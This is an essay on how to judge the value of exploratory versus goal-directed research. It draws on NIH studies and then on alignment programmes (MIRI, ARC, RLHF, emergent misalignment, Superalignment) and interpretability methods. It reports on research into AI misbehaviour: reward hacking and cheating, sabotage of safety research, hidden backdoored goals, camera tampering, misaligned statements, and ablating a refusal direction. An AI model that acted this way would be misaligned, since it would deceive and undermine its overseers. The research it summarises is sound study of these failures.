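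Findings were about ten times as likely to reach human testing when the original article had an author from industry. Companies may have pushed those findings forward, or they may have joined the projects that already looked most likely to work. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would give a funder a reason to involve a company early.

The bigger gap is that nobody followed 101 goal-directed projects for comparison. Research on stroke suggests that such projects might not have done much better. Ioannidis describes a review of 1,026 treatments tested in animals with the explicit aim of limiting brain damage. The treatments that were later tested in humans had worked no better in animals than the ones that were not. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in turning laboratory results into treatments for patients, and starting with a clear goal does not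 remove that difficulty.

### NIH grants and patents

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) looked for links between later patents and 365,380 grants, almost every grant that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2007. They found that 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent by the researchers or their institution, while 31% produced articles that private companies' patents later cited. For patents on approved drugs, the figures were under 1% for direct patents and 5% for cited articles. A funder who counted only its grantees' own inventions would therefore have missed most of the practical benefit visible in patents, which went to people other than the grant holders.

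Li and colleagues then divided the grants into basic and applied in several ways. Grants whose abstracts mentioned a disease did slightly better than the rest, at 35% against 30%. Grants for research involving humans did about as well as other grants. Among the grants unrelated to disease, work on simple organisms was almost as likely to lead to a patent as work on animals closer to humans. The comparison most relevant to exploratory work was based on who chose the topic. The NIH had requested research on a particular topic in 24% of cases, and investigators had proposed their own topics in the rest. The two groups led to patents at similar rates, although the requested research was slightly more likely to lead to approved drugs.

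Research unrelated to disease took longer to contribute to drug patents, but its contribution kept growing after the contribution from disease research began to level off. The applied grants would look better if judged after ten years, but the gap would mostly close by 25 years.

This is the best evidence available that basic and applied research lead to practical use about equally often, but it has two weaknesses that could hide a real difference. First, biologists who study flies or worms have an incentive to mention a disease in their applications, and Greek and Greek quote two who admitted contriving such connections. If many basic projects carry an applied label, the two groups will look more alike than they are. Second, the NIH exists to improve health, and its reviewers had already rejected most proposals before the study began. The result therefore applies to basic research that a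 practical agency thought worth funding, and is weak evidence about research chosen with no thought of use.

A citation in a patent is also weak evidence of influence. Applicants cite articles partly for legal reasons and may cite work they never used. Li and colleagues point out that their method can also miss real influence, since they counted only articles that a patent cited directly. They would not have counted an article that inspired a drug only through another article. The percentages are per grant, so they do not show how large the benefit was or how much benefit each dollar bought. A few discoveries usually account for most of the value, so two groups with the same share of successes could differ enormously in what those successes were worth.

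### Basic scientists on applied teams

The largest recent study looks at people instead of projects. In *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift*, Kaku, Bito and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate about 45,000 abstracts from most basic to most applied, then used the ratings to train a simpler model that scored 62 million papers. They called a researcher a basic scientist if the average score of their first ten papers fell in the most basic of five groups. They then examined whether papers with a basic scientist on the team had more citations.

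Papers with at least one basic scientist on the team were about 25% more likely to be among the 1% most cited in their field. When Kaku and colleagues compared papers alike in field, year, subject, team size and the authors' seniority and past success, the difference rose to 38%, equivalent to a chance of nearly 1.4% instead of 1%. Applied scientists made no comparable difference. The association with basic scientists was positive in most fields but negative in business, economics and the social sciences.

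Matching can remove only the differences that researchers measure. Basic scientists are concentrated in prestigious universities, and university is not among the matched characteristics. Better equipment, stronger colleagues or the university's reputation could explain part of the 38%. Successful teams may also find it easier to recruit basic scientists.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that exploratory projects are more valuable. A scientist who wrote ten basic papers and then spent twenty years on applied problems still counts as basic. One of the paper's examples is Demis Hassabis, who moved from cognitive neuroscience to leading Google DeepMind. The advantage also appeared among the most applied 40% of papers. The effect would therefore support hiring people with a background in basic science for goal-directed projects at least as well as it would support funding more exploration.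 But funders have some reason to worry about where such people will come from if nobody pays for basic work.

Kaku and colleagues also checked which papers patents cite. In medicine, patents cited the most basic papers most often, while in most other fields they most often cited moderately basic papers. This differs somewhat from the near-equality that Li and colleagues found, perhaps because Kaku's team sorted papers by their overall content and Li's team sorted grants by features such as whether they mentioned a disease. Neither result supports a strong general preference for applied research, but the patent citations don't favor the purest research in most fields outside medicine either.

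### The overall return on research

Hindsight's directors had hoped to calculate the return on each dollar of military research, but they gave up. More than 80% of the events had been used in more than one weapon, so the cost of each event would have had to be divided among several weapons. A better missile also came from many advances that worked only in combination, so there was no sensible way to credit any one advance with a share of the improvement.

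Economists have since avoided this difficulty by estimating the return on all research at once. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers start by imagining that the United States stopped all spending on innovation for one year. The country would save about 2.7% of a year's national income but lose a year of productivity growth, about 1.8%. Because later growth would build on a lower base, income would be 1.8% lower in every following year. If people discount the future at 5% a year, a permanent loss of that size is worth 1.8 ÷ 0.05, or 36% of one year's income. The benefit of the spending is therefore about 13 times its cost.

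This simple version assumes that all growth comes from measured innovation spending and arrives immediately. Jones and Summers allowed for delays and for the investment needed to put new ideas to use, and still found it hard to get the return below $4 for every dollar spent. When they added benefits to health and to other countries, the return could exceed $20. The exact multiple is uncertain, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that society gets back much more than it spends.

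The calculation combines university mathematics with the development of a new car, so it can't compare them. Jonathan Haskel and Gavin Wallis (2013) came closer by separating kinds of public research spending in Britain. Productivity growth in the market sector was strongly correlated with spending by the research councils, but not with the government's other civil research or with defence research. This is suggestive, since the councils gave scientists more say over their subjects. But the finding rests on a short series of annual figures for one country, many other things changed over the same period, and the councils also funded plenty of applied work.

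A more basic problem is that even if economists knew the exact return on past spending for each kind of research, that figure would be an average. A funder needs the marginal return, which is what the next unit of money would add. The kind of research with the higher average return can have the lower marginal return. In this invented example, a funder spends £30 million on exploratory work and £10 million on goal-directed work, funding the best projects in each group first.

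| | Benefit of exploratory work | Benefit of goal-directed work |
|---|---|---|
| First £10 million | 90 | 45 |
| Second £10 million | 40 | 35 |
| Third £10 million | 20 | 25 |

Exploratory work averages 50 units of benefit per £10 million, compared with 45 for goal-directed work. But moving the last £10 million of exploratory funding to goal-directed work would lose 20 units and gain 35. Moving a further £10 million would be a mistake, because it would lose 40 and gain 25. A large average return is a good argument for spending more on research as a whole, but it doesn't show how to divide the money. To estimate marginal returns, a funder needs to know something about the projects that just missed being funded and what others would pay for. Economists such as Ufuk Akcigit argue that companies left to themselves spend too little on basic research.

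### Patents, citations and reducing a risk

These results don't apply directly to alignment, because the studies measured whether somebody used the research. Alignment research is meant to make a catastrophe less likely, and its use by others is at best an indirect sign that it does.

Some valuable results would not lead to a patent. Google DeepMind's investigation of the Gemini shutdown problem was useful partly because it let people stop worrying about a more sinister explanation than confusion. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was useful because it showed that the original tests had been too reassuring. A proof that a popular method can never work might save years of effort, but there would be nothing to license.

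Citations have a different problem. They don't distinguish between making AI safer and making it more capable. RLHF, for example, has been used both to align language models and to help turn them into popular products, and both uses generate citations. A paper that sped up the development of dangerous systems could easily be cited more than one that helped people control them. This is much less of a problem in medical research, since a company that patents a drug usually wants it to do roughly what the original researchers hoped.

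It is also almost impossible to observe whether a project prevented a catastrophe. Suppose a project reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but in 99 cases out of 100 the world would turn out the same way without it. Even decades later, people would have no reliable way to tell whether the project had made the difference. They couldn't rerun the history of AI several hundred times and compare the outcomes, as a drug trial compares survival between groups of patients.

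A funder could observe whether research changed a decision, for example by leading a laboratory to delay a release, alter its training or abandon a safeguard that did not work. A small version of Hindsight could compare the safeguards that laboratories use now with those they used two or three years ago, and trace each improvement to its source. At three months per safeguard, as in the original, this would be cheap. The study should also record failed projects and the cost of each kind of work, or it would repeat the main faults of the backward studies. It would still find only research that laboratories had adopted, and an adopted safeguard can later fail on a more capable model.

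## What alignment research programmes set out to do and what they produced

Without a tracing study of that sort, the best evidence about alignment comes from the records of particular programmes, including some whose results no laboratory has adopted. Five have enough public material to examine: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theory of agency, the Alignment Research Center's attempt to explain neural networks, RLHF, the discovery of emergent misalignment, and OpenAI's Superalignment team.

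### Scoring a programme fairly

To score a research programme fairly, an evaluator first records what the researchers said they were aiming for before they had results. The evaluator then records what they produced and, separately, who used it. The next step is to guess what would have happened without the programme, since otherwise a team gets full credit for work that others were about to do. Finally, the evaluator records whether the work was exploratory or goal-directed at the time, because a lucky find can look planned in retrospect.

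Regrouping research topics afterwards can distort even an honest self-assessment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to predict how much progress it would make on each of its problems and then grade itself. For 2016 it expected significant progress on getting machines to learn human values and tolerate errors, and little on how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself. The opposite happened. By 2018 MIRI had merged these topics into one category, so the two mistakes cancelled out and the forecast looked good. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) pointed this out and counted the mistakes as failures, which few organisations would have volunteered to do.

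Survivorship bias is harder to correct, because people write about programmes that produced something, and the forgotten ones leave no record to score. There has also been little time for results to prove useful. The oldest result considered below dates from 2016, while much of the research in TRACES took decades to be applied.

### MIRI and the foundations of agency

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent most of the 2010s on the mathematics of ideal reasoners and decision-makers. Its researchers thought nobody could make a very capable AI system reliably safe without first understanding what good reasoning is for a system that has limited computing power and is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) called this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense. MIRI hoped to clear up enough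 basic confusions for people to think clearly about the technical risks before AI became potentially catastrophic.

The best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't represent a sensible guess about an uncomputed mathematical fact. For example, logic determines the trillionth digit of pi even if nobody has computed it. Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. Their algorithm sets the prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition makes the prices settle over time, become consistent with one another, and reflect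 patterns in mathematics long before anyone proves them. If no fast strategy can predict the digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" will approach 10 cents for digits far along in the sequence.

The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and its users so far have been other theorists. No AI developer is known to have used it to train or check a model. MIRI can claim nearly full credit for this elegant piece of mathematics, because so few people were working on the problem that the result would probably have come much later, if at all, without MIRI.

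The programme may have had more influence through its concepts. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others described how training might produce a model that has goals of its own and behaves well only during training. Hubinger later led an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers deliberately built models with hidden bad behaviour of this kind. Another team adapted insecure computer code from that experiment's training data and used it to discover emergent misalignment. Hindsight's teams traced paths like this one, though the later discovery didn't depend on any theorem about ideal agents.

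MIRI changed its strategy three times. In 2017 it began exploring new research directions while continuing its older theoretical work, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. In 2018 it decided to keep results private unless it had a reason to publish them, partly because it feared that a better understanding of intelligence would help people build dangerous systems. In late 2020 it announced that the directions it started in 2017 had largely failed. By early 2024 its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they turned to policy and public communication.

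Outsiders can't properly evaluate MIRI's unpublished research, and even the published part had a vague theory of change. MIRI's staff and supporters gave several accounts of how a theory of ideal agents would make an actual AI system safer. The early work was mostly goal-directed, because MIRI had published a list of theoretical problems and logical induction addressed one of them. Deconfusion, which aimed to make researchers less confused, was closer to exploration. Almost any surprising insight counted as progress toward that aim, and it was hard to tell when to stop.

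### ARC and explaining neural networks

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and began with the specific problem of training a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses those predictions to choose actions with good-looking results. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The model could predict the reassuring picture only by representing the tampering internally, so in a sense it would know about it. Training the model to tell people is difficult because an honest answer earns the same score as one that merely matches what a human would believe after watching the footage, whenever the human is fooled.

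*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard. ARC offered prizes for solutions in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but nobody solved the problem in general. Other researchers took it up, including Collin Burns and colleagues, who looked for signs in a model's activations of whether it represents a statement as true. Burns later led the main experiment of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

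ARC then moved to the more basic question of whether one can predict a network's behaviour by reasoning about its parameters instead of running it on examples. The researchers called such reasoning heuristic arguments. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can rest on assumptions that are plausible but not certain, such as treating two quantities as independent until there is a reason not to. This matters for safety because a model that does something terrible once in ten million conversations will probably look perfect in a test of ten thousand. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, explains that ARC first tried to estimate such small probabilities in trained language models, then fell back on simpler networks with random parameters.

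*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) gave the first strong result. An MLP is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs, which is usually done by running it on many inputs and taking the mean. ARC's method instead starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any inputs. It summarises the distribution with numbers called cumulants. The first are the averages, the next describe how pairs of units vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve.

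Let *n* be the network's width (the number of units in each layer) and *ε*² the acceptable average squared error. Sampling needs about 1/*ε*² inputs, each requiring about *n*² operations, or *n*²/*ε*² operations in total. Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs only about *n*/*ε*² operations for small enough errors. Ignoring constants, the advantage is a factor of *n*, so it grows with width. In experiments at width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

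The results on rare events matter more for alignment. Using only enough computation for 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have found no cases and given an estimate of zero.

All of this applies to untrained networks. Training puts structure into the parameters, and that structure is what makes a model capable or dangerous. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record the structure as training creates it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that this part of the plan consists largely of "half-baked thoughts", that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has mostly set aside a further idea, detecting when a model gets a good score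 for the wrong reasons, because nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture. AIcrowd, which runs machine learning contests, is helping ARC recruit outsiders to work on the problem of depth.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who leads ARC, puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He estimates that the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. These are one advocate's guesses in a post that also advertises jobs, but they are unusually definite, which gives a funder something to check. ARC's work is goal-directed, since it judges each theorem by whether it brings ARC closer to explaining trained networks. Christiano nevertheless says in a footnote that he underrated scientific understanding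 in 2016 and now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work.

ARC also started an evaluations project, ARC Evals, that its theory did not require. According to METR's page *Paul Christiano*, this project became METR, now a leading independent evaluator of AI models. METR has probably had more practical influence than anything else ARC has started, but heuristic arguments should not get the credit, because the evaluations were a separate project with separate staff.

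### RLHF and the acceleration of AI

RLHF has been by far the most widely used product of alignment research. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a simulated robot could learn a backflip without anyone writing a formula for a good one. It learned from about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better. Many researchers had thought that training on human judgements would require far too many of them. Christiano meant the project as a first step towards harder methods, in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone.

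OpenAI then spent several years applying the method to language models and released ChatGPT, which it trained this way, in November 2022. Every leading developer has since used RLHF or a similar method. RLHF made models much better at following instructions and more likely to refuse harmful requests. It hasn't solved the larger problem, because a model trained on people's approval can learn to win approval for bad work. Debate and other harder methods also took longer to arrive than Christiano expected. He had thought they would start to work on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. In 2026 he wrote that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent".

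Some people in the field think that RLHF did more harm than good by speeding up AI. A model that does what users want is easier to sell, and sales attract investment in more powerful models. RLHF could make a model much more useful. In OpenAI's own tests in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training.

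The fullest argument about the size of the harm was in the early 2023 comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half the product's impact to RLHF. The commenter argued that in the year and a half or more between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano replied that ordinary fine-tuning on good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT caused a shock because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, which they would have discovered soon anyway.

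Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first appeared. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that. Christiano accepted a figure in that range. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the new money would go disproportionately to the most ambitious laboratories. If RLHF accounts for half of the commenter's estimate, it brought powerful AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by a few days.

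None of these figures is a measurement. Another participant thought the investment totals were badly inflated, because they implied that large companies could hire tens of thousands of people in a year. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened and insulted users in February 2023. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the chatbot's behaviour was some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning was a poor substitute. Both sides also agreed that the number of companies drawn into the race might matter more than a few weeks.

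Christiano's main defence was that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. That is probably true, but it reduces his responsibility for the benefits as well as the harm. If others would have built it two years later, he is responsible for only two years of extra acceleration, and for only two years of better-behaved models and earlier research on the method's flaws. The acceleration then looks real but modest, and whether the benefits outweighed it depends on how much safety researchers learned from having the method early, which is very hard to estimate.

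The concern about speeding up AI extends beyond RLHF. One participant in the discussion thought that safety-minded people had sped up AI more by helping to train large language models than by inventing RLHF. ARC's estimation method, if it ever works on trained networks, could make some kinds of training more efficient as well as safer. MIRI's policy of secrecy would have limited the danger, but it would also have deprived the work of outside criticism. A funder can reasonably ask of any proposal whether developers would want the result even if they cared nothing about safety. If they would, the work is more likely to speed up AI, and it also needs the funder's money less, since companies have their own reasons to pay for it.

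### Emergent misalignment

In late 2024 Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were finishing a paper on whether language models can describe behaviour they have learned in training. They had already submitted it to a conference and could have published it straight away, but decided to run more experiments. One of these, taken from a backlog of failed attempts, tested whether a model they had trained to write insecure code could describe this behaviour.

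In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley (2025) describes asking the model how aligned it was with human values while he was trying it out. He says he doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code. The model rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested checking whether it really was misaligned. It refused a dangerous request, as a normal model would, but when they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it gave a clearly misaligned answer after some attempts.

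Betley calls the team very lucky and lists ways it could have missed the effect. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak. Even the final wording of the "three thoughts" question brings out a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues call the finding "A coincidental discovery". The initial finding was therefore unplanned by the team's own account, but the team was already studying strange effects of fine-tuning. Unlike Edison, who noticed his effect and went back to working on the lamp, the team stopped to investigate.

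*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports the systematic experiments that came afterwards. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

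Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Neither training on secure code nor training the model to comply with harmful requests produced the effect. The third comparison used the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class on security, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was the same, the model must have been learning something from the apparent intent behind it. Betley and colleagues found a similar effect after training only on number sequences produced by a model with evil instructions. However, they chose questions that bring out the effect, and they acknowledge that such answers may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

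Other teams followed up within months. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find components that correspond to a misaligned character. One of them, a "toxic persona", became more active after training on bad data. Brief further training on harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Casademunt and Juang's method of removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, which came from a goal-directed project, also substantially reduced emergent misalignment, an effect that an exploratory project had found by accident.

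Anthropic tested whether the effect occurs under more realistic conditions. Owain Evans, who supervised the original project, described the result in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Anthropic trained a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in unrelated ways, and it tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic had it work on a real codebase. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the damage, much as requesting insecure code had in the original comparison. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it had started using this approach when training Claude.

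Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect, and that researchers in a small survey had not expected it. A funder who required a theory of change for that result could not have funded it. But developers fine-tune models constantly and have strong reasons to investigate when one starts praising Hitler, so somebody would probably have found the effect within a few years. Betley found it sooner by luck, and the early warning mattered because companies were then expanding reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

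### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a clearly goal-directed research programme. A team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run many copies of it.

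The team's main publication, in December 2023, studied a substitute for the problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues had a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, label the training data for the much stronger GPT-4, to see whether GPT-4 would copy its supervisor's mistakes. On a range of language tasks GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, and with an adjustment that gave more weight to its own confident answers, it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5. The method worked much less well for predicting which chat answers people prefer, the judgement that RLHF depends on. The team also helped set up a $10 million grant programme, and its interpretability researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million components on GPT-4.

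Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%.

The programme missed its aim, but this is weak evidence about whether the research plan was sound, because OpenAI stopped it with three years left and apparently without providing the resources it had promised. Anthropic has since built AI systems that beat experienced researchers at correcting well-understood alignment failures, which suggests that the intermediate goal was at least reasonable. Researchers can't rely on a pledge of computing power if the company can withdraw it whenever it needs the processors for a product, but they can at least enforce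 the terms of an outside grant.

### Comparing the five

The entries under "Probably without it" are guesses, and reasonable people could change several of them.

| Programme | Aim | Main result | Users so far | Probably without it | Kind at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A theory of reasoning good enough to make advanced AI safe | Logical induction; concepts about hidden goals | Mostly theorists | Much later, or never | Goal-directed, then exploratory |
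| ARC | Get models to reveal what they know; explain networks | A precise problem; better estimates for untrained networks | Other researchers | Later and less precise | Goal-directed |
| RLHF | Train AI on human judgements | The standard way to train chat models | All leading developers | A few years later | Goal-directed |
| Emergent misalignment | Test whether models can describe what they have learned | Narrow bad training can cause broad misalignment | OpenAI, Anthropic and many academics | Within a few years | Exploratory |
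| Superalignment | Align superintelligence by 2027 | Experiments with weak supervisors | Other researchers | Similar work elsewhere, somewhat later | Goal-directed |

The two results with the most users, RLHF and emergent misalignment, are also ones that others would probably have reached before long. Logical induction has hardly any users, and hardly anyone else would have done it. When many people want a result, many are likely to look for it, so a funder who judges alignment research by adoption alone will tend to reward work that was going to happen anyway.

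Five cases are enough to refute sweeping claims. Open-ended work is not always too slow to matter, because research on emergent misalignment began with an idle question and changed how a laboratory trains its models in about a year. Work aimed at a named alignment problem can also produce something developers will use, as RLHF did.

These five cases can't provide a success rate for either kind of work. If RLHF and emergent misalignment count as successes and the rest as failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, even if the five were a random sample. They are not random, because all five are famous, and emergent misalignment would not be on the list if Betley had asked a different question that day. Nobody has counted the exploratory projects that found nothing. The sample also omits interpretability, one of the field's largest areas. The cases are not independent either,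 since Christiano led both the early RLHF work and ARC, and Leike worked on the 2017 RLHF paper before co-leading Superalignment.

The table has another weakness for comparing exploratory with goal-directed work. MIRI and ARC mainly produced theory, while RLHF and emergent misalignment came from experiments on actual models. That difference explains who has used the results at least as well as the way the researchers chose their next step does. To separate the two explanations, one would want a goal-directed theory programme that developers had adopted, or a long record of exploratory experiments that includes failures.

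## How projects find out whether they are making progress

Interpretability, which those five cases leave out, has produced the field's most open argument about how a team can tell whether it is making progress. Developers adopting a safeguard is a rough sign of success, but it usually comes long after the team had to decide whether to continue. Until then, most teams depend on measures they choose themselves. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had spent months improving a measure from which it learned very little, and that it had changed its way of working.

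### What a sparse autoencoder does

The measure came from work on sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break activations into components because a single number in the activations rarely stands for one thing. A network seems to represent far more concepts than a layer has numbers, so it stores the concepts as overlapping patterns across many numbers, which researchers call superposition.

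To build an autoencoder, they first collect activations while the model reads a large amount of text. Let *x* be the list of activations for one word, with perhaps a few thousand numbers in it. The first half of the autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list of strengths, *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, nearly all of them zero. Each strength belongs to a component with its own fixed direction *d*, a list as long as *x*. The second half multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, giving a reconstruction *x̂*:

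*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

During training, the optimiser adjusts both halves to make this quantity small:

|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. The rest is a penalty for using components, and λ sets its size. The penalty discourages the autoencoder from using many components, so it might represent the word "Paris" with a strong "capital city" component, a weaker "France" component and little else. Without the penalty, it could copy *x* almost perfectly with a jumble of meaningless components.

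Training doesn't give the components meanings, so researchers work them out afterwards by reading the passages where a component is most active and checking which words it makes the model more likely to write. In the work behind Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a language model wrote most of the labels and people wrote the most important ones. The component labelled "fictional content and entities" was number 1,016,802, which gives some idea of how many there were.

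### Why better reconstruction taught little

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team hoped they would provide an understandable version of any activations, which would have made many other problems in interpretability easier. It judged each design by how few components it used and how well the reconstruction could replace the original activations. A common way to check the replacement is to put the reconstruction into the model in place of the original and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

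Some new designs scored better, but the team couldn't use the scores to answer its question. Suppose a new design cuts the loss in prediction from 10% to 7%. The remaining 7% might be noise that nobody needs to understand, or it might contain the one pattern that shows the model is lying. The team had some reason to think it was more than noise, because larger autoencoders found new concepts in what smaller ones had left out. Nobody expected a perfect score, and nobody could say what imperfect score would be good enough. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda admitted to having learned little in the first half of 2024.

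The team learned more once it tested the autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable components would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did badly at removing particular knowledge from a model. They did seem to help with detecting personal information, although simpler methods worked better on purely English data. They were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, such as components that track whether a model knows about a person, or signs that a model was planning ahead.

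Google DeepMind concluded that autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that simpler tools work better when they do, and it moved most of its effort elsewhere. Some of the early work was probably unavoidable, since someone had to show that the method could run on large models at all. But the classifier test didn't require a perfect autoencoder, so the team could presumably have run it months earlier.

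### Working backwards from a goal

Nanda had been moving away from the aim of fully reverse-engineering models for a while, and had already discussed the change with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in July 2025. The December announcement laid out a procedure for the new approach. The team starts a goal-directed project with a theory of change and picks a stepping-stone goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Nobody can work on future models yet, so the project also needs a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for the goal. To choose a proxy task, researchers imagine having succeeded at it. If that success wouldn't make them believe they were closer to the North Star, they need a different task.

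A proxy task can test understanding as well as performance. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked other researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. A team can also test its understanding by making a prediction that could fail. Nanda and colleagues claimed that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with those requests, and it did.

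Researchers then try the simplest method first. They might change the instructions, read the reasoning the model writes out, steer the model, or train a probe, which is a basic classifier for detecting a concept in the activations. They design a new method only if these fail. In the Gemini shutdown investigation, researchers followed this rule and never needed a more elaborate method. Google DeepMind thinks interpretability researchers, including its own, are biased towards elaborate methods because these are more satisfying to work on.

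The procedure depends on some beliefs about timing. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five. But it says it would want quick feedback even if such AI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress mostly consists of shorter steps. Someone who rejects that view of progress has good reason to reject much of the procedure, whatever they think about timelines.

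### Two weeks to get a signal

The team has looser rules for exploratory projects. Researchers should start in a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, such as a recent model that reasons at length or one that has misbehaved in actual use. They can then follow their curiosity for a period fixed in advance, without thinking about proxy tasks. Every few days they should stop and ask what the main idea is. At the end of the period they should look for a proxy task that their findings help with, and they may choose the task to fit the findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, and if they still can't, they should drop the project.

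Google DeepMind aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. It calls this target aggressive and says that projects with slow experiments need longer. A team can still spend more than two weeks on a hard problem, because it can give up on one approach after two weeks and begin another.

A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin shows how such a period can end. They wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason step by step, so they compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two made similar predictions almost everywhere, with the big differences at the start of certain sentences, especially those where the reasoning model backtracked with a word like "Wait". When they gave the base model that word, it continued fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack and that training had mostly taught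 it when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write the reasoning while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. It is useful only as a test, since it would probably have failed if the explanation had been wrong.

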